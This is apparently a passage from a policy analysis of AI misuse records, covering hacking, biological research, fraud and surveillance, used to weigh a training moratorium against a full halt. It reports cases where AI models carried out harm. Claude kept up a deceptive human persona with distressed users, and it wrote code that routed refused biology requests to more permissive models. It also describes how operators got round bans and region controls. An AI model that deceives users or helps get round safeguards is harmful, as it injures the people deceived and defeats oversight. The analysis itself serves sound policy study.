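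Anthropic agrees that the attacks are familiar. The operations in its September report relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. The companies differ on how much AI changed the attacks. OpenAI saw a Chinese-speaking group become somewhat more efficient at work it was already doing. Anthropic writes that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of the operations it describes, and that lone individuals ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

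Some of the disagreement may come from timing. OpenAI published its account before Anthropic disclosed the highly automated espionage campaign of November 2025, and all the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report are later still. OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), did little to settle the disagreement because its case studies are mostly about scams and covert influence campaigns. Each company also chooses which cases to publish, so the difference between their reports need not reflect a difference between their users.

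OpenAI and Anthropic also measure different things. OpenAI asks whether a model gave attackers abilities they could not have found in public sources, while Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A model that only made attackers faster would show no new abilities under OpenAI's test but would still provide uplift. Speed can also increase harm, because an attacker who finishes in an hour can move on to another victim the same day.

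Models below the top of the range can help attackers do more than repeat known attacks. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first known case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use it widely, but their own mistakes probably interfered, and the maker has since repaired the flaw. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google thinks they are unlikely to have used Claude Mythos. Anthropic banned a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that had obtained more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month from one automated process.

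### Evidence from victims

An independent measure would start from break-ins and count how many involved AI. The closest to this is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecommunications company. It draws on almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces, and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its key findings do not include an estimate of how many involved AI.

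Verizon reports that the median attacker researched or used AI help for 15 techniques. Most AI-assisted malware work concerned well-known methods, with a median of 55 existing malware examples that did the same thing. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved methods with at most one known example. These findings closely resemble Anthropic's account because they come from the same source. TechTarget reports that Verizon's researchers worked with Anthropic on the analysis, and Guru and colleagues confirm that they supplied 11 months of the data in their own study. Verizon's figures therefore cannot serve as an outside check on Anthropic's.

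The breach data are independent of Anthropic, but they are hard to connect to AI. Exploited software flaws became the most common way into victims' systems, accounting for 31% of breaches, while abuse of stolen credentials, previously the most common, fell to 13%. AI may have contributed, since News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026) quotes Verizon as saying that attackers used it to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But in 2025 organisations also fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws that Verizon tracked, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median organisation had 50% more of them to deal with. More flaws left open for longer would have given attackers more opportunities even without AI.

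Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, appeared in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but the median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875, and 69% of victims paid nothing. There was no sign in these data that AI had helped criminals extract more from each victim who paid. Criminals could still have earned more in total by attacking more victims.

Verizon's data end in November 2025, just before the period Anthropic's September report covers, so they cannot be used to test Anthropic's claim that attacks changed in 2026.

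### No recorded attacks with the strongest models

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. In every cyber case in the September report, attackers had used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet or Opus families. Withdrawing only Fable and Mythos would have prevented none of these operations, which did considerable harm.

That result depends heavily on the date. Fable 5 was open to the public for only about two of the nine months in the report because it was suspended in June. Before June, the strongest publicly available Claude model was an Opus model. A full halt in March 2026 would have withdrawn that model and might have disrupted some of the operations. How much harm this would have prevented depends on whether the attackers could have managed with Sonnet or a competitor's model. Anthropic's general statement lists the model families but not the versions, so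 it is unclear how recent a model the attackers needed.

Anthropic credits its safeguards with greatly reducing what Mythos can do for an attacker. Fable 5's strict classifiers also gave criminals good reason to use something else. If the safeguards are why no cases appeared, keeping a well-protected model in service during a pause may do little harm. But if attackers had too little time to find a way in, cases will appear as the model stays available. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, especially by people with stolen keys. Its records don't cover what people did with OpenAI's first public model at the Critical level, which came out in September, after the period ended.

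### Products that outlast a ban

Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases, but a ban only stops a person from using the model through that account. It does not remove anything they have already built with the model, including hacking tools. The clearest examples of this in Anthropic's report concern surveillance and weapons.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform intended for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work on Claude but did not affect the platform, which the customer runs on its own computers with a local language model.

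In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. But by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built a simulation toolkit that works offline, so it can continue at least part of its development work without access to any provider.

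A full halt would achieve less in these cases, because withdrawing a model for everyone, like a ban, would leave such products in place. Suppose, for illustration, that people finish 10 harmful tools a month with a deployed model, that each tool stays useful for a year, and that weaker models can't be used to make them. After a year, 120 tools are in use at any time. Under a training-only moratorium that number stays constant, giving 1,440 tool-months of use over the next year. Under a full halt it falls by 10 each month, giving 780. The full halt therefore prevents only 46% of the use in its first year, but all of it in the second.

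Counting requests to the model would be misleading for this kind of misuse, because the requests would stop on the day of the halt, while the harm would continue for months through tools people had already built. Some of the harm would therefore occur under either policy, so the first-year leakage is smaller than one would estimate from the number of people using the model. An earlier halt would prevent more of the harm, since people would have had less time to build tools.

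How long the tools stay useful depends on what they do. Malware becomes less effective as security vendors update their products to detect it, and the Russian operators relied on AI agents to keep theirs working. Without a capable model, they would have had to do more of that work by hand. The Yemeni simulation toolkit should stay useful much longer, because the physics of rocket flight does not change.

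## Providers' records of biological misuse

AI companies have published much less about biological misuse than about hacking, and what they have published is harder to interpret. Stolen mailboxes and ransom notes leave little doubt about what a hacker wanted, but a virologist who asks a model to help with a grant application may be working towards a vaccine, a weapon or a publication.

The fullest account is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also describes the Russian espionage operation and the ShinyHunters affiliates. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. The company describes five cases and withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

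### Five research projects that used Claude

In all five cases, the users got round controls meant to keep out people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

| Subject of the research | Model that answered | What the classifiers stopped | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Not named | The request for help with a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
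| Avian influenza | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Use of stronger models for this work | Mostly clerical help with analysis and planning |
| Orthopoxviruses | Opus 5 | Nothing | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | Not named | Very little | A catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones |
| Bacterial and viral proteins | Not named | Very little | Help with redesigning toxins and writing progress reports |

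The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research at a military institute. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform used a "zero data retention" service, under which the provider does not store what customers write.

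Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce needless refusals. The chikungunya research continued. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which other model received the refused requests or whether it answered them. It is therefore unclear whether the block did more than delay the researchers.

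The classifiers had more effect in the influenza case. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. People have almost no immunity to these viruses, which have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread easily from person to person. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, then moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged that a more capable model would have helped substantially more. A full halt would have made no difference in this case because it would have left models this weak in service.

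Opus 5 gave much more help in the orthopoxvirus case. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one customer had the model draft an entire grant application for research on this family of viruses, which includes smallpox and mpox. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plan and the contingency plans. The classifiers did not intervene because the application was explicitly about making a virus less virulent. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone trying to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences.

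Opus 5 came out in July 2026 and Anthropic's report covers activity up to August, so this customer was using a very new model. A moratorium that prevented Opus 5's training would have left the customer with an older model. A full halt in August would have changed the case only if it had withdrawn Opus 5 as well as Fable 5. It might not have, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough to answer the biology requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers block. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, none of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

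Withdrawing Opus 5 would probably not have stopped the research either. The application described access to high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses. Scientists with such access can write their own applications, so the model may mainly have saved them time. The model helped more if its hypothesis was better than one they would have thought of themselves.

The last two cases concern toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules, along with software to optimise them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the catalogue also included starting points for paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in quarterly reports.

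Anthropic's classifiers let most of this work through because they are designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists designing new molecules. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for their biological work. The venom researcher presumably still has the software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological tools may have capabilities that tests of either alone do not reveal.

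Headlines were more reassuring. According to Gounder's subtitle, Anthropic blocked "five concerning chats". But Anthropic itself reported that its classifiers blocked requests in the first case, restricted the second researcher to weak models, and let through most or all of the work in the other three.

### Research with two uses

Anthropic concludes that states of concern are carrying out significant dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and that their scientists routinely evade its controls to use Claude. It does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases meant harm, and it does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is currently bringing biological threats closer. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

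Some readers were more certain. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, describing the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park*, writes that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or do harm, and takes the operator's quick return as a sign of a hidden agenda. But the operator ran a service for researchers who disliked refusals, and so had a business reason to regain access to Claude quickly, whatever those researchers intended.

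Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the research was not suspicious on its own because all the pathogens already circulate and threaten public health. Military involvement doesn't show that research is meant for weapons either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that endanger its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country had such a programme. A company that sees only a user's conversations has little of this evidence.

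Koblentz says that evading Anthropic's controls could be a sign of secrecy, but could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools for their careers. The second explanation is at least as good, because Anthropic blocks whole countries, and any scientist in those countries who wants to use Claude has to evade the block, including those working on vaccines. The vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, because they hid details from their readers, not from Anthropic, though ordinary scientific or commercial secrecy might account for them.

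Even the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An investigator with a complete record of their conversations and an honest answer from each of them about their intentions would have classified most of the programme as harmless.

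Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account because it withholds the identifying details. The National (2026) quotes an X user's complaint that the media were repeating claims nobody could verify. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*, notes that the company planned to go public that autumn. Anthropic could benefit from looking vigilant, but it also disclosed that its classifiers let much of the work through and that a banned operator quickly returned.

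### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

This count is the closest thing to a rate in the biological record, and it is easy to misread. Mondo's *Razvijali biološko oružje pomoću AI?*, a Bosnian news story, reported about 35 attempts by malicious actors between November 2025 and September 2026. The count actually covers one month, and most of the projects in it were ordinary work rather than suspected weapons work.

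Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 had dual-use potential. If most were ordinary, the number could be anything from a few to about 17. The sweep also had no comparison group. Laboratories in the United States and Europe do dual-use research too, and if it made up as large a share of their use of Claude, the sweep's findings would reflect modern biology in general more than hostile states in particular.

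### Requests to ChatGPT about poisons and pathogens

The best-known evidence from OpenAI's records is a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information.

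The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. The company lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they feared blocking health researchers.

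These users were very different from the scientists in Anthropic's cases. Many asked openly for something harmful, which Anthropic considers a sign that a person is not very sophisticated. Even with accurate instructions, such a person would lack the skill and equipment to carry them out. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites scientists who make this point about viruses. A lack of hands-on skill may also have held back the novices in the Active Site trial. The influenza researcher's group probably had both the skill and samples of the virus. The larger group of known users is therefore less capable, and its size doesn't show how many trained people seek help.

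People also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, reports that the Journal considered it unclear whether those conversations were real attempts or tests of the systems' limits. Some ChatGPT users may also have been testing it, although one reportedly asked about a poison and then mentioned wanting to kill their parents.

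Governments would struggle to compile their own records of biological misuse. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law does not generally require companies to report queries about pathogens and poisons, and that OpenAI contacts the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk.

Some governments publish general assessments of the threat. Sørensen reports in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Denmark updated its national assessment of man-made biological threats in the summer of 2026, for the first time since 2020. An assessment updated that rarely cannot keep up with models that change every few months.

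### Why these records do not give a rate

A rate requires at least a count of misusers over a known period, and press accounts of the Journal's investigation differ even on the period. Pearl places the hundreds of requests in the summer of 2025, The Decoder dates them from that summer onwards, and the Romanian account dates the conversations the Journal examined to early 2026.

Even with a clear period, a company would still have to decide whom to count. Suppose that 10,000 biologists use a model and 10 of them work for a weapons programme. An excellent team of investigators flags 90% of the weapons researchers and only 1% of the others. It would flag 9 weapons researchers and about 100 other biologists. If the number of weapons researchers then doubled to 20, the total flagged would rise by only about 8%, from 109 to 118. A new classifier or a busy month could easily cause a change that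 small, so the company would probably miss the doubling.

In hacking cases, a victim's report of a theft sometimes helps investigators sort the guilty from the innocent later, but such evidence is rare in biology. Most flagged researchers will never harm anyone, whether they are harmless scientists or weapons scientists whose government never uses the weapon. Investigators might also fail to recognise an attack. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that health authorities often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread.

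A ban does not show what a person would have done either. In a case unrelated to biology, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI's staff had seen the conversations but could not know that this user would later be accused of killing eight people. It would be even harder to predict an attack that might take a trained team years to prepare.

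The researchers switch between companies' models. The chikungunya platform's users could appear in Anthropic's records as people whose requests were blocked and in a competitor's as ordinary customers. Adding the two companies' figures together would count some people twice and miss those whose requests no company stored. An outside body with access to several companies' records, possibly the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, could correct some of these errors. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes the lab as the first of its kind and reports that it will have £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its announced aims are to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

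### One attack against years of routine misuse

The event people fear most is an attack that kills a very large number of people. A few years without one say little about its probability. If such attacks happened at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be

e^(−rT).

This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3 ÷ T. Four years without an attack would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.75 a year. Nobody believes the rate is close to that high. The result is weaker for recent models. Opus 5 had been in service for only about five months by December 2026, and five months without an attack rules out only rates above about seven a year.

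The probability of an attack greatly affects the expected harm because it is multiplied by so many deaths. Suppose, using invented figures, that under a training-only moratorium, routine misuse of deployed models for poisoning and similar crimes kills 20 people a year, and that a full halt would reduce this to 15. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses the models in an attack that kills a million people, and that a full halt would halve that chance. In the second row of the table, the attack is 100 times less likely.

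| Yearly chance of the attack under the moratorium | Expected deaths a year, moratorium | Expected deaths a year, full halt | Leakage | Part of leakage due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 | 65 | 55 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 | 15.5 | 5.5 | 9% |

Nearly all the leakage in the first row comes from an attack that will probably never happen, while nearly all of it in the second comes from routine crimes. Yet providers' records would almost certainly be identical in either case. Even at the first row's higher probability of an attack, there is a 99.9% chance that ten years would pass without one. Ruling out that probability with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without an attack. An attack would kill as many people as 50,000 years of routine misuse at 20 deaths a year.

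A government that judged a moratorium by the harm recorded during it would therefore count only the 20 deaths. Most of the moratorium's benefit may come from keeping stronger models from raising the chance of an attack, and the government would miss that too, because it would not appear in providers' records.

A programme that used a model to plan experiments during a one-year pause might not have a usable weapon until several years later. Counting harm only during the pause would miss any resulting harm, so estimates for biology need to cover a longer period than those for fraud or hacking. As with finished hacking tools, some of that later harm would occur under a full halt too.

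Estimates of the probability have to come from other sources, such as experiments on how much models help, intelligence about weapons programmes and expert judgement about each step of an attack. Analysts can still use the records to correct some of the assumptions behind those estimates. Anthropic's cases show that scientists with state funding and high-containment laboratories used Claude, and that one of them was using a new model within weeks of its release. Without these cases, an analyst might have assumed that state laboratories would avoid American models for fear of being watched.

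Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Weber also wants to limit them to trusted researchers. Developers could restrict access this way during a training-only moratorium, which would remove part of the leakage without taking a model away from everyone else. The restriction would burden legitimate scientists, and Sørensen writes that Anthropic's existing limits have already frustrated many of them. It would also require much stronger identity checks than those the chikungunya operator got past within days.

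## Records of fraud, from providers and from victims

Fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone, and many report it, so police and banks can count much of the harm without relying on AI companies. Nobody can yet do this for biological misuse. It is still hard to tell how much of the fraud involves AI, because police and banks rarely learn whether a model wrote the fraudsters' messages, and the AI companies that see those messages rarely see the payments.

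### A network of dating apps

In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps. Claude had helped build the apps and played most of the people on them, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day.

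The studio made its money from the conversations. Users had an allowance of matches and messages and bought coins in the app to get more, so a persona never had to ask anyone for money. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

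About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio hired these people to do things Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users back on social media, which reassured doubtful users. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time for the workers to choose from, and an image-editing model made profile pictures, so no single AI provider could see the whole operation.

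Anthropic would have struggled to recognise the fraud from any one exchange. The instructions given to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app, whose users know they are talking to a machine and want it to stay in character. The dating service was fraudulent because its users paid believing they were talking to people, and the conversations did not show this. A classifier looking for forbidden content would mostly have found flirting and small talk.

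One clue was the order to conceal the automation, although a role-play app might give a similar order. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Better evidence came from outside the conversations. The studio ran its traffic through throwaway accounts and could hide its payment pages while Apple and Google reviewed the apps. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with both companies and other AI developers. It did not publish an estimate of how much users had paid.

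The studio automated more of the work than earlier operators had, though it used no new technique. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that wrote replies for romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. The scammers still had to run the conversations themselves, whereas most of the dating-app personas ran without a human operator.

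### Romance and legal scams run from Cambodia

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three steps: making contact, stirring up an emotion such as attraction or fear, and extracting money. In February 2026 it described two operations, both very likely based in Cambodia, that had used ChatGPT at every step.

OpenAI named one of these scams Date Bait. It targeted young Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining with paid social media advertisements for a dating and escort service. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. The scammers then invented one last, larger fee, and blocked each victim once he had paid as much as they thought he could.

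The scammers also used ChatGPT to manage the business. They used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim in the final step. At least one user asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

The other operation, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). They promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then demanded a 15% fee in advance. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style, but also to make fake bar association cards.

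| Operation | What AI models did | What people and other tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | Helped build the apps, wrote most of the conversations, suggested replies, made pictures | Workers made video calls, and users paid through the apps |
| Date Bait | Wrote advertisements, played the receptionist, translated, drafted messages, kept records | Paid advertisements found the victims, workers guided them on Telegram, and victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet |
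| False Witness | Translated, wrote posts and legal-sounding messages, made false documents | Advertisements and fake websites found the victims, who paid in cryptocurrency through private messaging apps |

OpenAI concluded in a report that AI-written content did not appear to be decisive in the operations it had studied. The Date Bait scam seems to have reached much of its audience through targeted advertising. In an influence campaign in the same report, some posts from an AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because of differences in the accounts that published them. Withdrawing a model would not remove the scammers' advertisements or accounts.

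The scammers' own messages suggest that Date Bait dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. At $5,000 a day, such an operation would make about $1.8 million a year.

A later case shows how much human labour these businesses still used. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which combined investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026) reports that the group used ChatGPT to create personas, translate conversations and write promotional material. OpenAI also found signs that some scam compounds were forcing trafficked people to commit crimes.

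### Losses that victims report

The largest public count comes from IC3, the centre that False Witness impersonated. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and these account for 4.3% of the losses.

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
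|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Compromise of business email | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar frauds | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The shares for individual crimes are approximate because the FBI's full breakdown by type covers only about 60% of the AI-related complaints and 89% of their losses.

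The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence at all. This rule misses victims who never suspected AI, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far it was involved. The dating-app case suggests that the rule could miss many victims. In two weeks, one studio's personas talked to more people than filed AI-related complaints with the FBI in all of 2025. Not all of them lost money, but those who did had little reason to mention AI, because they thought they had been talking to a person.

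The rule can also overcount. A victim who paid for a bogus "AI trading robot" would probably mention AI even if the fraudster had used none. Investment fraud accounts for at least 70% of AI-related losses, so complaints like this could inflate the total considerably. Actual losses from fraud that used AI could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million. That figure also includes losses that the same criminals could have caused without AI.

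The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show a trend. British figures show a rise, though from a very low base. In the 2024–25 financial year, the City of London Police, who lead the country's response to fraud, received 193 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. In 2025–26 they received 956, and reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

Better reporting may explain part of that rise. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*, a new national reporting service opened in December 2025, and people may also have become quicker to suspect AI. All AI-related losses still equal only about 1% of the £879.8 million that UK victims lost to investment fraud alone in 2025, whereas the FBI's label covers 7% of American investment fraud losses. The two bodies probably record AI differently,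 since fraudsters have no obvious reason to use it so much less in Britain.

British victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which public figures seemed to endorse an investment. Some believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking checks. Fraudsters make such material with video and voice generators, which a moratorium on frontier language models might not cover. Victims' reports probably overstate the share of AI fraud that uses video, because victims can later learn that a celebrity's endorsement was fake but may never find out that a model wrote the messages they received.

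### The growth of fraud before and after chatbots

Total losses provide a rough check on AI's effect that does not depend on anyone recognising its use. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and to $20.9 billion in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so reported losses grew about 2.5-fold in the two years before chatbots were widely available and about twofold in the next three. Growth slowed, when it should have sped up if chatbots had transformed fraud. The pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency may have raised the earlier figures, so AI could still have added to losses after 2022.

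Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) reports that payment fraud cases in British bank data rose 11% in 2025 to 4.06 million, while losses rose only 4% to £1.28 billion, so the average loss per case fell by about 6%, to £315. The National Assessment Centre (2026), part of Britain's National Crime Agency, says that criminals probably have to target more people to keep up their profits as prevention and public awareness improve. AI can help them by making it cheaper to contact people.

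*UK fraud losses rise as AI scams drive new warnings* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that losses from payments victims were tricked into making rose faster, by 19% to £576.4 million. Persuasive messages matter most in this type of fraud, so the increase is consistent with an effect of AI. But banks have also strengthened their technical defences, which gives criminals a reason to target customers instead.

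### Whether fraud needs a frontier model

If fraudsters can manage with older or cheaper models, neither a halt on training nor a full halt would deprive them of much. The known cases mostly support this view.

The National Assessment Centre finds that criminals use generative AI to improve existing frauds but have not yet used it to create entirely new ones. Criminals can also rent phishing kits, software for faking a caller's identity and kits for making false identity documents. One of the largest frauds the centre describes came to light in February 2024. Criminals used tools far older than the models of late 2026 to fake video of a company's employees in an online meeting, and tricked a finance worker into transferring £20 million.

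Much of the work in the two scams OpenAI described in February 2026 was translation, advertising copy and flirtatious messages, which don't require the best model available ten months later. Anthropic does not say which Claude model played the dating-app personas, but neither Fable nor Mythos was used for them or in its cyber and biological cases. A full halt in December 2026 could therefore have removed the most capable models and still left fraudsters with models as good as those they had used in the spring.

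The dating apps also allow an informal comparison between models, because Claude and a weaker model both wrote to users of the same apps. A worker chose among the weaker model's suggestions, while Claude wrote without supervision. The studio may have paid for Claude because the weaker model could not sustain a conversation alone. If so, this kind of fraud needs a competent model but not necessarily one of the best. That is consistent with the experiments in which automated phishing tools from 2024 got as many clicks as human experts.

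Cost gives fraudsters another reason to avoid the top models. Suppose that each of the 2.36 million messages required a model to read 2,000 tokens and write 50. The two weeks of messages would cost about $5,300 with GPT-6.1 Terra, or 21 cents for each person contacted, and about $42,500 with GPT-6.2 Astra, or $1.70 a person. A studio that earned a few dollars from each user would need a clear improvement in sales to justify the more expensive model.

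Providers' records cannot show how many fraudsters already use open-weight models, because someone who runs one on their own computer has no account to ban. A scammer who mainly wants translation could probably switch to such a model easily. OpenAI noticed in October 2025 that the people it banned increasingly seemed to use several models.

How much fraud a full halt would prevent depends on how much of it requires one of the most capable models. The shares in the following example are invented. Suppose that AI played a part in five times the losses that the FBI labelled AI-related, or about $4.5 billion a year, and that a third of those losses would not have occurred without AI. If 5% of that third required one of the most capable models, a full halt would prevent about $74 million in losses a year, less than 0.4% of everything reported to IC3. If half did, it would prevent about $744 million,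 or 3.6%. Nobody has measured the share that requires the most capable models, but the cases suggest that it is closer to 5% than to half.

Potential victims also use models to protect themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. The ratio comes from OpenAI's internal data and measures uses, not money saved or lost. Checking a suspicious message probably doesn't need a frontier model, so withdrawing only the best models wouldn't weaken this defence much.

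The argument is weakest for frauds that still depend on human workers. The dating-app studio paid people to make video calls, and the Cambodian networks needed staff to guide their victims. Criminals had faked a video meeting by 2024, but in a fraud worth £20 million. A model that could hold a convincing live video call for a few cents, or run a long investment scam without supervision, would let a small group reach many more victims. A moratorium on training alone could delay this, but only if fraudsters couldn't get the same result by combining existing models with better software.

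## How an unchanged model becomes more useful to attackers

Fraudsters and hackers may not need a new model if they can build better software around an old one. A halt on training freezes a model's parameters, but people can still give the model better tools, let it work longer on each task, pay less for each attempt and copy one another's methods. If the rules exempt small training runs, developers can also train it a little further. The worked example assumed that a frozen model's misuse hazard either stays constant or doubles every 24 months. Evidence on each of these routes helps to judge which assumption is closer to the truth.

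### Gains after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain. If an enhancement makes a model trained with an amount of computation C perform as well as an unenhanced model trained with a larger amount C′, the gain is C′ ÷ C.

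The survey "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" includes Toolformer, a small model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Most of the improvements in the survey were equivalent to increasing the original training computation more than fivefold, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

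| Technique | Changes the model's parameters? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
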